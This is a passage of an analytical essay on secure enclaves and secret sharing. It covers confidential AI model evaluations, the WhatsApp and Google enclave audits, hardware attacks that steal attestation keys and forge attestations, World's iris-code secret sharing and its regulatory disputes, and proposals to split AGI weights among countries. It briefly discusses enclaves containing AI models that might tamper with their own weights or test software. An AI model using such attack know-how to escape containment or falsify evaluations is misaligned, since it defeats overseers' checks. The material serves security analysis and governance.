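Some of the work should get easier with practice. If both sides approved a standard test program, they could reuse it with new prompts, and their lawyers could reuse the contract. NIST has arranged to run evaluations with OpenMined's software and expects the results to inform voluntary standards. But each update to the software changes its hash, so somebody has to decide whether to accept the new version.

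Evaluating larger models this way will take more technical work. Flash-Lite ran on one H100, but the largest models need many chips working together, and the protected system would have to include all of them. In 2024, Trask and colleagues warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal information about the model.

The 2026 report also suggests that enclaves could help contain models with advanced hacking skills. If such a model tampered with its own weights or the test software, the hash would stop matching and the enclave would halt. This seems optimistic, because the enclave measures each layer of software as it loads, so a change made in memory afterwards would not affect a hash that the processor had already signed. To detect such a change, the system would have to keep measuring itself during the test, and the report does not describe how.

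Participants in 2024 wanted something like the lock icon that web browsers show for an encrypted connection, and Trask and colleagues adopt this as the long-term goal. With such an icon, most people would not have to compare hashes. But a browser's lock shows only that the connection is secure, and even a fraudulent website can have one. An icon for evaluations could likewise confirm that an enclave ran the code both sides had approved, but not that either side had been able to read it. The icon could have appeared for the Gemini test even though AVERI had approved code that it could not fully inspect.

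## What security audits and hardware attacks show about enclaves

AVERI approved the Gemini test on the assumption that the enclave would run only the approved code. Auditors and academic researchers have found several ways to break that assumption while the attestation still looks correct. The fullest public account concerns WhatsApp's Private Processing, which uses an AI model to summarise messages.

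WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, can't read them, but an AI model has to read a message to summarise it. Meta therefore runs the model in enclaves with AMD processors and NVIDIA H100 chips. Before sending anything, the user's app checks the enclave's attestation and confirms that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has entered the software's fingerprint, or hash, in a public log. Outside researchers can use the log to see which software Meta has run and look for hidden flaws in it. Another company, Fastly, relays the requests so that Meta can't tell which user sent them.

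### The WhatsApp audit

*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports on an audit that the security firm Trail of Bits carried out for Meta before the launch. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on it in February 2025, with full access to the source code and working machines. They assumed an attacker inside Meta who could physically reach the servers, but they did not try physical attacks or review AMD's and NVIDIA's firmware or the services run by Cloudflare and Fastly.

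They found 28 issues and rated eight of them high severity:

| Problem | Possible consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The enclave loaded configuration after the measurement | Unapproved code could run under an approved fingerprint | Fixed |
| The measurement left out descriptions of the hardware | A fake device could read the enclave's memory | Fixed |
| The app accepted old attestations | Someone who broke into one enclave could impersonate it indefinitely | Fixed |
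| The app relied on the firmware's own report of its updates | A chip with known flaws could pass as up to date | Fixed |
| The app accepted fingerprints from test logs | Software that nobody monitored could pass | Fixed |
| The enclave did not check the NVIDIA chip's attestation | An impostor device could record messages | Fixed |
| The app accepted any genuine AMD chip | A key stolen from a chip anywhere could deceive the app | Partly fixed |
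| Outsiders could not rebuild the software | A hidden change could go unnoticed | Partly fixed |

Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues and partly fixed four. It chose not to fix the other eight, all of low or informational severity. Trail of Bits' blog post about the audit, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, opens by saying that Meta has patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised the privacy model. This slightly overstates the fixes, given the last two rows of the table.

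### What a fingerprint leaves out

The configuration problem matters most to anyone who approves code by its fingerprint. The fingerprint identified the software WhatsApp's enclave started with. After this software was measured, the enclave read a configuration file from the host, and some settings in that file could make it load extra code. An insider who controlled the host could have added a program that copied every message, and the phone would still have received a genuine attestation with the correct fingerprint.

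If an attestation reports only a hash of the program, but the enclave's behaviour also depends on its settings, then anyone who approves the hash approves the program with any settings the host can supply. In WhatsApp's case, the settings could bring in new code, so approving the hash meant approving almost anything.

One remedy is to measure the settings too, so that the attestation reports H(p, s). The other is to write p so that it rejects any harmful s. Meta took the second approach with the configuration file, so the enclave now accepts only a small set of characters and refuses settings known to be dangerous. This gives an approver more to review, because the list of dangerous settings may be incomplete. For the hardware descriptions, Meta added a start-up check, and any tampering with them now changes the fingerprint.

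In a joint evaluation, the company might supply a settings file that determines whether the program keeps debugging logs. An evaluator who approved only the program would have no control over the logs. The evaluator should therefore insist on approving the settings file too, or on a program without that setting.

Model files can cause similar problems. Meta's fingerprint for a folder of model files or prompts covered the contents of the files but not their names. An insider could rename the files so that the instructions for short conversations applied to long ones, without changing the fingerprint. Meta has left this issue open, arguing that such files can't contain code that runs in the enclave. That may be good enough for a messaging service, but a swapped model file could invalidate an evaluation's result even if no secret leaked.

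Meta also lacked reproducible builds. Hess and colleagues believed that a single Meta engineer could have hidden malicious code in the system they first reviewed, and that even Meta's security engineers would probably never have found it. This was partly because staff built an important component by hand. Meta has since automated its builds and keeps records of where each one came from, but outsiders still cannot reproduce all of them. The auditors recommended that two engineers from independent teams approve each new fingerprint, one responsible for the code and the other for checking that the automated build produced the fingerprint. Both would still answer to the same company's management, as the two approvers at Anthropic do.

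### Google's Private AI Compute

Google's Private AI Compute does a similar job for phones, using Gemini models in the cloud to handle requests that are too demanding for the device. The security firm NCC Group spent 100 person-days reviewing it in 2025, including 15 on the public report. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) lists 11 findings: three medium risk, four low risk and four informational.

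Two of the medium-risk findings would let an attacker exhaust a server's or an app's memory. The third was that the timing of requests might reveal which user had sent them. Google said that it was working on the first two and that the number of users made the timing attack difficult.

The absence of high-risk findings doesn't show that Google's system was safer than Meta's. NCC Group's review excluded the AMD enclave platform and the phone apps, and the consultants had to trust Google on some points. For example, they watched by screen share as Google crashed three programs to show that no copy of the memory remained. They also could not tell whether some programs used security-relevant settings that Google's log did not track. If they did, Google's fingerprints would have the same kind of gap as Meta's.

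The larger difference is that Google checks the attestations of its own servers. A phone using Private AI Compute relies on a key that Google's systems will use only for servers approved by Borg Prime, the company's central control system, which checks the hardware evidence. At the time of the review, only Google and auditors it admitted could verify the system.

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says that nobody but the user can access the user's data, "including Google". Anderson and colleagues reached a narrower conclusion in their review for NCC Group, finding that the system strongly protects against malicious insiders and robustly limits the exposure of user data "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". They considered this exception unavoidable because Google also designs the AI chips that process the data. Google plans to let outside experts inspect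 the attestation evidence, which would make misuse easier to detect.

Fastly and Cloudflare have small roles in both systems, so Google's and Meta's privacy claims depend partly on them. Both relay requests for Google, and either could help Google identify a user. Anderson and colleagues thought this was most likely to happen through a court order. In Meta's system, Cloudflare and Meta could together rewrite the public log's history.

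### Physical attacks on server enclaves

Neither audit tested what someone with physical access to the hardware could do. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that place a small device between a server's processor and its memory. In the table, SGX and TDX are Intel's enclave technologies, SEV-SNP is AMD's, and DDR5 is the newer type of server memory.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
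|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | KU Leuven, Birmingham | Georgia Tech, Purdue | Georgia Tech, Purdue |
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Enclaves affected | SGX, SEV-SNP | SGX | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |
| Cost of equipment | About $50 | Up to about $1,000 | Under $1,000 |

According to The Hacker News (2025), Battering RAM's device behaves normally at first, then redirects protected memory to places the attacker controls. WireTap and TEE.fail only eavesdrop on memory traffic. Because these processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way, an eavesdropper can recognise repeated values and sometimes work out a key. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand parts, with tweezers and a soldering iron.

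In the most serious result, Chuang and colleagues stole attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. An attacker with such a key can sign a false report that any software is running in a genuine enclave, even when there is no enclave. The team also ran AI workloads without protection while presenting a valid NVIDIA attestation from a different computer, and extracted a signing key from software inside an enclave on AMD's newest server chips.

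TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system, as Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes. This is a real obstacle for a burglar, but a company that runs its own data centre already has that control.

The chipmakers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. AMD said in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations for Battering RAM or TEE.fail. Intel (2025) said that an optional integrity mode on its newer processors adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM, and that users should understand how well the platforms they trust are physically protected. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update could not change the memory encryption on existing chips.

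The makers' position is consistent, and they had published it years earlier. But many customers use enclaves because they don't want to trust the operator. Chuang and colleagues showed, for example, that a dishonest operator of BuilderNet, a system on the Ethereum blockchain that handles millions of dollars a month, could extract its secrets and profit from them undetected.

### What has changed since

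A year later there was still no hardware fix, according to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026). Developers have instead looked for ways to prove who has custody of a chip, since ordinary attestation shows which code is running but not where. Intel now lets a machine's owner sign a certificate for it. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of chips and their locations, and a majority of several independent organisations must approve each addition. Sakurai's scheme lets any organisation certify its chips, whichever company made them, and adds about five milliseconds to a check.

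AMD has offered cloud companies a signing key that a company's machines share and that identifies them as belonging to that company. Sakurai considers this useful evidence that a machine is in the company's custody. Hess and colleagues had advised Meta against it, because an attacker who broke one chip could steal the key and impersonate any machine in the fleet. Their objection seems strong when the attacker might be an insider who can choose among thousands of chips.

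Physical custody doesn't stop every attack either. In 2026, researchers announced Fabricked, an attack that lets a malicious cloud host read and alter the memory of AMD enclaves and forge their attestations. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack works every time and needs no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another software-only attack, which extracts the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's older Milan processors. Hess and colleagues had already recommended that Meta exclude that generation.

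### The parties an enclave user must trust

An enclave divides trust among several roles, but one company can hold most of them:

| Role | What a dishonest holder could do | WhatsApp | Private AI Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Build in a weakness or certify a false chip | AMD and NVIDIA | AMD, and Google for the AI chips |
| Cloud operator | Attack the enclave from the host machine | Meta | Google |
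| Software author | Hide a flaw in the approved program | Meta | Google |
| Attestation service | Vouch for the wrong software | Meta's app, with Cloudflare's log | Google |
| Whoever has physical access | Steal keys and forge attestations | Meta's data-centre staff | Google's data-centre staff |

Any one of these parties may be able to defeat the enclave alone, so adding roles does not create a threshold.

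Joint approval therefore offers less protection when one approver also runs the data centre. Suppose that a company and an evaluator must both approve every program, and an outside firm hosts the enclave. To read the evaluator's questions, the company would need help from that firm or a flaw in the approved code. If the company hosts the enclave itself, its own staff could steal an attestation key, set up a false enclave and receive the questions directly. PySyft would still require the evaluator's approval, but the false enclave need not run PySyft. The 2-of-2 rule would then protect the evaluator from careless or dishonest employees, but not from a company determined to cheat.

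If the evaluator hosted the enclave, the company's weights would be at risk in the same way. An outside host is safer for both parties because it would have less to gain from either secret and could lose its cloud business, although it could still attack the enclave and take both secrets.

Proof that an organisation has custody of a machine doesn't protect against that organisation. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the certified organisation's machines. In the Gemini test, AVERI would have learned nothing new from a certificate showing that the machine was in Google's data centre.

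### Raising the cost of cheating

Defenders of enclaves can reply that ordinary servers usually offer less protection. An engineer can come across questions in an ordinary server's log by accident, but exploiting a flaw in an enclave or tampering with a machine in a guarded building has to be deliberate. A company that ordered either would need staff to carry it out and keep quiet. That protection is probably enough for questions of modest value.

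Physical inspection could make hardware attacks even harder. Hess and colleagues recommend locked enclosures, numbered tamper-evident seals, and switches that cut the power when someone opens the case. (Proposals to enforce treaties on AI chips rely on similar enclosures.) They also recommend that outsiders help inspect new hardware when it arrives, because a seal is useless if someone has already extracted the chip's key.

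In a joint evaluation, the party that doesn't run the data centre should choose the inspector. The inspector could record the chip's identifier so that the evaluator can accept attestations only from that chip. A broken seal discovered after the test would expose the cheating but could not make the questions secret again. For a test lasting a few hours, the inspector might therefore stay with the machine. These measures would not stop a software attack such as Fabricked.

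Using hardware from several makers can make a test's result harder to alter unnoticed, but it also gives an attacker more ways to see the questions. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking each of two makers' enclaves, and the chances are independent. If the parties run the whole test on both and compare the answers, the attacker must break both to alter the result unnoticed, which has a 1% chance of happening. But breaking either one would reveal the questions, and the chance of that rises from 10% to 19%. The chances are unlikely to be independent, since TEE.fail affected both Intel and AMD, and one company's staff might have access to both machines.

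To protect the questions as well, the parties would have to split them into shares so that neither enclave ever held a readable copy, and preferably put the two machines in different companies' data centres. The model would then have to run on the separate shares. Anderson and colleagues consider this infeasible for now, because these methods can handle simple tasks such as producing a digital signature, but running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation.

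## World's iris codes and computation on secret shares

Computing on secret shares is impractical for a modern AI model, but it is already fast enough to compare eye scans. World (formerly Worldcoin) issues a credential, World ID, that lets people show online that they are human. Each person is supposed to get only one, so World checks every newcomer's irises against those of everyone already enrolled. Until May 2024 it did this with an ordinary database of readable iris data. It now splits the data into secret shares held by outside organisations. Their power depends on what they can do with their shares, alone and together.

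### Adding and multiplying shares

Shamir's 1979 method hides a secret in a random curve. For a 2-of-3 threshold, the curve is a straight line. This example uses arithmetic modulo 11, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 11, so 13 becomes 2.

To share the secret 7, the person who knows it picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. The secret is the line's value at x = 0. The three holders each receive one of the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 2 and 5 modulo 11.

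Two points determine a line, so any two holders can recover the secret. The first two, for example, calculate 2·10 − 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. One holder alone learns nothing about the secret, however much computing power they have. The first holder knows that the line has the value 10 at x = 1, but each of the eleven possible secrets fits that point with a different slope, and all the slopes were equally likely. A general k-of-n scheme uses a polynomial of degree k − 1, which takes k points to determine.

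Suppose the holders also receive shares of a second secret, 2, from the line g(x) = 2 + 5x:

| | Holder 1 | Holder 2 | Holder 3 | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of the first secret | 10 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Shares of the second secret | 7 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Each holder adds its two shares | 6 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Each holder multiplies its two shares | 4 | 2 | 8 | 3 |

Adding two lines gives another line, so each holder can add its two shares without contacting anyone. Any two of the results are enough to recover the sum, as in 2·6 − 3 = 9.

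Multiplying two lines gives a parabola, which takes three points to determine, so recovering the product requires all three holders. They calculate 3·4 − 3·2 + 8 = 14, which is 3 modulo 11, the correct value of 7·2. The formula for two holders would incorrectly give 2·4 − 2 = 6.

Multiplying by a third shared secret would give a cubic, which takes four points to determine, and there are only three holders. So they must first convert their products into shares that lie on a line, which requires exchanging messages. Each holder splits its product into three new shares and sends one to each of the others. If they split 4 with the line 4 + x, 2 with 2 + 2x and 8 with 8 + 4x, the first holder ends up with 5, 4 and 1. It combines them with the same weights as before to get 3·5 − 3·4 + 1 = 4. The other two get 5 and 6 in the same way. These three results lie on the line 3 + x, so any two holders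 can again recover the product, which none of them has seen yet.

Addition therefore takes very little work, while a chain of multiplications requires the holders to stop and exchange messages at each step. World's check relies heavily on an exception, the sum of many products. The holders can multiply all the pairs and add up the results on their own machines, then exchange messages only once, at the end, to return to a line.

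### How World compares irises

World's scanner, the Orb, turns an image of each iris into an iris code of 12,800 bits and a mask that marks unreliable bits, such as those from areas covered by an eyelash. Two scans of the same eye never give exactly the same code, so the system treats two codes as a match if the fraction of usable bits that differ is below a threshold.

Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale MPC*, describe how three holders can do this on shares. They write a usable 1 as −1, a usable 0 as 1 and a masked bit as 0. Then they multiply the two codes position by position and add up the results, so that every agreement adds one and every disagreement subtracts one. For the short codes (−1, 1, −1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1, −1, 0), the total is 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. If d is the total, m the number of positions usable in both codes and r the threshold, the codes match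 when:

d > (1 − 2r) · m

With a threshold of one third, the short codes match, because m is 4 and the right-hand side is about 1.3.

A full check has five steps:

1. The Orb splits the newcomer's codes and masks into shares, one for each holder.
2. Each holder multiplies its shares of the new code by its shares of every stored code and adds up the products. It does the same with the masks.
3. The holders exchange messages to compare each total with the threshold. This gives them shares of a yes or no for every stored code.
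4. They merge these answers into shares of a single bit, which is yes if the newcomer matches anyone.
5. They reveal that bit. If it is no, they store the newcomer's shares.

The second step involves 12,800 multiplications for each pair of codes but very little communication. The third step is slower because the holders have to work through the difference between two numbers bit by bit, and each bit depends on the one before. This takes 31 rounds of messages for the 32-bit numbers in World's design.

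Bloemen and colleagues tested the design on three groups of eight NVIDIA H100 chips. It checked 32 people against about 4.2 million stored codes in 1.94 seconds, or 4.29 billion comparisons a second. Each person needs 62 comparisons per stored code because the system tries both eyes at 31 slight rotations. The multiplications took 0.37 seconds and the threshold step took 1.57. On one ordinary processor core, the method made 690,000 comparisons a second. Janus, an earlier system designed to stop people from registering twice for humanitarian aid, made about 400 a second with homomorphic encryption.

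TACEO, an Austrian company that helped design the protocol, says its network performs World's uniqueness checks and secures nearly 18 million users. Checking a newcomer against that many people would require about 1.1 billion comparisons, which would take roughly a quarter of a second at the speed of the 2024 test. Arithmetic on secret shares is no longer too slow for this kind of task.

But the speed makes it harder to keep the holders apart. Bloemen and colleagues estimated that checking ten people a second against ten million others would need about 130 gigabytes of communication every second. They expected the machines to sit in the same data centre and planned to rent all of them from Amazon, which is the kind of shared infrastructure the ICO warns about.

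### From one database to outside holders

World reached the present arrangement in stages. The first change, in May 2024, separated the data much less than one would expect from the word "shares". The Bavarian data protection authority, BayLDA (2025), describes this change in a decision on World.

The two holders of the shares were Tools for Humanity GmbH, part of the group that develops the Orb, and Worldcoin Europe, a subsidiary of the Worldcoin Foundation, which was then responsible for the data. Both used Amazon's cloud. When someone enrolled, Tools for Humanity received the readable iris code, compared it with its own shares and passed it on to Worldcoin Europe. Worldcoin Europe compared it with the other shares and sent back its partial results, which Tools for Humanity added to its own. Each company therefore saw every new code in full before storing its share.

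World then moved to three holders. Least Authority, an outside auditor, reviewed that version in November 2024 (*World*, 2024) and further changes in February 2025. World launched the new system in May 2025 as anonymized multi-party computation (AMPC), according to Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025). The Orb itself now splits each iris code, and the holders learn only whether two codes match, not how similar they are.

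| | Who held the iris data | Who saw a newcomer's readable code | Who could read the stored codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until May 2024 | The Worldcoin Foundation | The foundation | The foundation |
| From May 2024 | Two companies tied to World | Both companies | The two companies together |
| From May 2025 | Outside organisations | None of the holders | Any two of the three holders |

The last entry assumes that the system follows the published protocol. The holders' identities are harder to establish. Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships* names four organisations that ran the system at its launch: the blockchain company Nethermind, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, the Korean institute KAIST and a research centre at UC Berkeley. Neither Tools for Humanity nor the World Foundation ran a node. The published protocol has three computing parties,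 and the article does not explain how the four organisations divided those roles. It also reports that Nethermind stores the database. If the database includes all three shares, Nethermind could read everything, and the other holders would add little protection.

The membership has probably changed since. In September 2025, World announced that UTEC, a Peruvian university, had joined (*Worldcoin Advances Quantum-Secure AMPC with UTEC Peru*, 2025). The Next Web's *Austrian startup TACEO launches a network that runs sensitive computation* lists Nethermind and the Czech Technical University in Prague among the operators of TACEO's network, but it's unclear whether all of these operators hold iris shares. Tools for Humanity's *Privacy Policy* (2026), in force since July, refers only to "universities and other parties that enjoy public trust". The policy should include a current list, since users'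 privacy depends on whether any two of these organisations would collude.

### What the holders control

The same policy says that the shares can serve to determine uniqueness "but nothing else". The arithmetic doesn't impose this limit, because holders who can add and multiply shares can, in principle, compute anything about the hidden codes. The limit comes from the program they run and their unwillingness to run a different one.

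A small change to the program could matter a great deal, even with the same data. If the holders skipped the fourth step of the check and revealed the separate answers, they would learn which stored record matched the newcomer, not just that one did.

How many holders it takes to do something depends on what they are doing:

| Action under the published protocol | Holders needed |
|---|---|
| Run the normal check | All three |
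| Rebuild every stored code | Any two |
| Make a stored code unrecoverable by deleting shares | Any two |
| Falsify an answer | Any one |

Any one holder can therefore stop new enrolments by refusing to take part. This is weaker than a veto, because the other two can work out the missing share. In the example, the first two holders know that the line goes from 10 to 2, so the next value is 2·2 − 10 = −6, which is 5 modulo 11. They could give that share to a more willing replacement. A single holder who objects to a new use can delay it and make the dispute public, but preventing it requires two holders.

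The last row of the table results from the protocol's assumption that every holder follows the instructions, even if some are curious about the data. Suppose the third holder in the multiplication example reports 9 instead of 8. The others then calculate 3·4 − 3·2 + 9 = 15, which is 4 instead of 3, and nothing looks wrong, because any three points fit some parabola. A dishonest holder could use this kind of error to let someone enrol twice. *BioBind* (2026), which uses World ID as a design example, points out that a signature on the verdict would not help, since it confirms where the verdict came from, not that the holders calculated it correctly. Stronger protocols can catch such cheating, and Bloemen and colleagues say theirs can be adapted to do so, but the version they describe, like similar earlier work, assumes that nobody cheats.

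Holders can inspect the code, since World has published it, but it is less clear whether they decide which version runs. Neither Biometric Update nor the privacy policy mentions a right to approve updates. A university has real control over how its share is used if it builds the software from the public source and reads the changes before installing a new version, but if it automatically installs whatever World's developers send, it is mostly providing a computer. World could settle the question by publishing its agreements with the holders.

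Even a careful holder might miss a new use that needs no new code. For example, the police could take a suspect to an Orb to find out whether that person has a World ID. The holders would receive random-looking shares, run the usual program and return a yes or no, just as they would for a willing newcomer. In Nissenbaum's terms, the flow would have a new recipient and no longer depend on consent, but neither change would be visible in the computation. Whoever decides which scans the system accepts controls such uses. *BioBind* therefore treats the origin of a scan as a separate condition, which secret sharing does not satisfy by itself.

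Google's recent system for collecting statistics from phones limits by design what the people who help unlock the data can reveal. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, explain that each phone encrypts its figures and sends them in a single message. Google's server adds up the encrypted messages, and small committees of phones hold hints that help unlock the total, with random noise added. The resulting key works only for the total. An enclave runs the server's part, and an attacker who broke into it would still not find any individual's figures. Google plans to use the system to measure how well SafetyCore, an Android service that supports protection against unwanted content, performs on people's phones. The design suits sums, which need no multiplication of secrets, but would not work for World's check in its present form. It also gives committee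 members little control. Their phones take part automatically, using software that Google supplies, whereas a university could at least read World's code and switch off its own machine.

### Whether shares are personal data

World argues that a share is a random number, so splitting an iris code makes it anonymous. If that is right, European data protection law no longer applies to the stored shares, and nobody has a legal right to have them deleted.

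BayLDA rejected this argument in December 2024, holding that the shares are both personal and biometric data. At most, World had pseudonymised the codes, so someone with the right additional information could still connect them to a person. BayLDA led the case because World's main European establishment was in Bavaria. The register of the EDPB (2024), the board of European data protection authorities, lists authorities from 20 other countries as concerned in the case.

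One of its reasons was that the two holders were not independent. Their contracts required them to process the shares on the Worldcoin Foundation's behalf and follow its instructions. BayLDA called such a company an "extended arm" of the organization that instructs it, and saw no important difference between this arrangement and having two foundation employees look after two databases. The close ties between the companies and their shared use of Amazon's cloud further reduced their independence.

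World replied that its contracts forbade the holders from merging the shares and imposed a penalty for doing so. BayLDA answered that the foundation could change its instructions at any time and could release a holder from the penalty. World also thought it implausible that an attacker could break into both databases, or that Amazon would combine them. BayLDA considered neither possibility remote enough to ignore when the biometric data of several million people was at risk, and added that governments might demand the shares.

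This part of the decision is convincing and applies well beyond iris codes, because a threshold protects people only if the holders of the shares are free to refuse. BayLDA also said that the result might differ if an independent third party processed some of the shares on its own authority. The universities may meet that description, but only if World can't instruct them to do something new.

BayLDA's other main reason does not depend on who holds the shares. World uses the shares to tell each person from everyone else and so decide whether to enrol them. BayLDA considered it contradictory to process data for this purpose and deny that it is personal, whether or not anyone can merge the shares. If courts accept this, data protection law will still cover the shares when universities replace World's companies as holders. The argument is strong for the system as a whole, which does recognise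 people, but weaker for a single university, which cannot recognise anyone from its own share.

BayLDA accepted that splitting the codes might improve security, but its decision did not settle whether this had made them secure enough and left a detailed technical examination for later. It reprimanded the foundation for having stored readable codes until May 2024.

World appealed and, according to BeInCrypto, said that the findings "largely pertain to outdated operations and technologies" that it had replaced in 2024. This objection is partly fair, because the decision covered the two-company version and not AMPC, but it doesn't address the argument about purpose.

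Spain has been more cautious about World's return than about the legal status of secret shares. In March 2024 its data protection authority ordered World to stop collecting data in the country. AEPD's *Worldcoin commits to stop its activity in Spain* (2024) reports that World then made a binding promise not to resume until Bavaria's regulator had reached a decision. In January 2026, Tools for Humanity told the Spanish authority that it would restart in Barcelona, and that the multi-party computation system AMPC anonymises data once it leaves the Orb.

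The authority responded with a formal warning. AEPD (2026) said the plans might still involve biometric data, because the Orb turns images of a person's irises into a code to check that the person is unique. It found that World's impact assessment had not resolved whether the processing was necessary and proportionate, and that World's privacy documents did not explain the legal basis for handling biometric data. The authority also doubted that users fully control the copy on their phones, since they can reach it only through World's app. Under European law, such a warning means that planned processing may break the rules. It is neither a ban nor a ruling on whether AMPC shares are personal data. Tools for Humanity's policy of July 2026 still says that no participant in World retains personal data from the scans.

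### Deleting an iris code

The outcome of this dispute affects whether enrolled users can have their data deleted. From 2 April 2024, World let users delete their iris codes, but it withdrew the option on 8 May as it moved to secret shares, a change that made the data safer. It told BayLDA that it had no duty to delete the shares because they were not personal data.

World has a reason to resist deletion, because someone who deletes a code could enrol again and get a second World ID. A person banned from an online service could then return as a new user, and a fraudster could collect many identities by repeating the process. World told BayLDA that going further than it already had might defeat the purpose of the system.

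BayLDA nevertheless ordered the foundation to delete the codes and shares it had collected through its European operations up to the date of the decision, and to let people request deletion in future. World would also need a person's explicit consent to keep their data for comparison with later enrolments. It had relied on consent only for enrolment, and had claimed a legitimate interest in keeping the data afterwards. The foundation would have to pay €50,000 if it failed to carry out any of the main orders. The deadlines start only when the decision becomes final, so an appeal postpones them.

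Deletion is technically feasible. Inversed Tech's *MPCv3 HNSW Specification Document* describes a planned version that would store most codes in a graph that links similar ones. To check a newcomer, the system would follow the links towards the closest match instead of comparing the new code with every stored one, which takes far fewer comparisons but occasionally misses a match. When someone asks to leave, the system would delete that person's iris data at once and remove the remaining links in the background. New codes would spend their first day or two in a simpler list, where deletion is easier.

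World would also have to find the right record, although it says that nobody can link shares to a person. The user's phone keeps a copy of the iris code, so with the user's permission the holders could search for that code and reveal which record matched. Once two of the three holders had deleted their shares, the third would be useless, so two universities could honour a deletion request even if the third holder ignored it. The user would have to trust that the two had kept no copies.

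## Proposals to split a model's weights among several holders

Countries could also split an AI model's weights so that none of them could run the model alone. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes that a group of countries build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together and each hold an encrypted part of the weights. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can.

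### An international project

MacAskill wants to prevent any one country from controlling AI far more capable than people, because that country could become a world dictatorship. He also wants the project that builds this AI to have at least a temporary monopoly, so it can slow down at dangerous moments. He would rather the project be run by a coalition of democracies than by the US alone, partly because each member would fear the others and insist on checks and balances.

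The project's nine founding members would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Members would agree not to train the most advanced models outside the project, which would hire one or more AI companies to do the training.

The US would hold 52% of the votes, and the other eight founding members would share 15%. The project would reserve 10% of its equity for countries that follow its rules and sell the remaining 23%. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the US could make them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members.

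MacAskill accepts a US majority because he thinks the US would refuse anything less, and would probably dominate AI even without the project. His model is Intelsat, which the US and its allies set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US began with 60.1% of Intelsat's votes but needed another 12.5% for important decisions.

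Two technical measures would guard against the US breaking the agreement, for example by seizing the data centres once AGI exists. First, the data centres would be spread across the founding members' territory, with half of them in the US, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to the data centres' kill switches. Second, "if technically feasible", each founding member would hold part of the encrypted weights, and decrypting the weights would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

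MacAskill calls the note a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. The newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, adds in a footnote that the US might not tolerate the kill switches. It suggests that each founder could instead own some of the project's chips and be able to destroy them at any time.

### Votes and parts

A two-thirds threshold would require six of the nine founders to decrypt the weights. The newsletter version gives Shamir's secret sharing as one way to do this. Any four founders could block decryption, but a single founder could not.

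This threshold doesn't match the votes. The other members have only 48% of the votes, so the US can block any major decision, but six of the other founders could decrypt the weights without the US. The US would probably ask for a scheme that always needs its part. For example, the founders could split the key into two halves, give one to the US, and share the other among the remaining eight so that any five could rebuild that half.

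The opposite conflict could also arise. Suppose the US uses its majority to set the model to work on military research inside the project, and this counts as an ordinary decision. If the Netherlands refuses to supply its part, the weights can still be decrypted as long as six others supply theirs. But if Germany, Japan and South Korea also refuse, the weights stay encrypted, even though the four countries might have only 8% of the votes between them.

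MacAskill's note doesn't specify whether a founder that loses a vote must supply its part. Requiring this would fit his purpose better, since he introduces the parts to guard against a country that breaks the rules. Founders could then refuse only if the vote broke the treaty, but somebody would have to judge whether it had.

Under Intelsat's deadlock rule, if members had not agreed after 60 days, some important decisions needed only 8.5% of the votes besides those of the US. The founders could imitate this by giving a neutral organisation a spare part of the weights to release after 60 days, so that five willing members would be enough. That organisation could also release the part early.

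The draft treaty in the note's appendix gives the smaller members less protection. It omits the kill switches and the split weights, and it lets a two-thirds vote settle major decisions without separately requiring the founders' agreement. Companies can buy equity but get no votes. If they bought all 23% for sale, the US would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, just over two-thirds, and could amend the treaty alone.

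### Joining the weights to run the model

The simplest design splits the weights only while they are stored. With Shamir's method, each share of a one-terabyte file would also be a terabyte, so the founders would more likely encrypt the weights and split the short key. To run the model, six founders would send their shares to a data centre, where a computer would rebuild the key and decrypt the weights.

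From then on, whoever controls the data centre has a full copy, and the founders can't take it back by refusing to cooperate further. The split therefore protects a model that nobody is running, such as one awaiting a decision about whether it is safe to use. It does little about the danger MacAskill describes, because a government would be most tempted to seize AGI while it was in use, perhaps in a data centre on the government's own soil. The company that trains the model would also have the full weights before the split, unless the founders protected the training as well.

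Alternatively, the founders could release the key only to approved code running in an enclave. Each founder would check that the enclave is running that code before sending its share of the key. This would let the founders approve a program that answers medical questions, for example, and reject one that copies out the weights.

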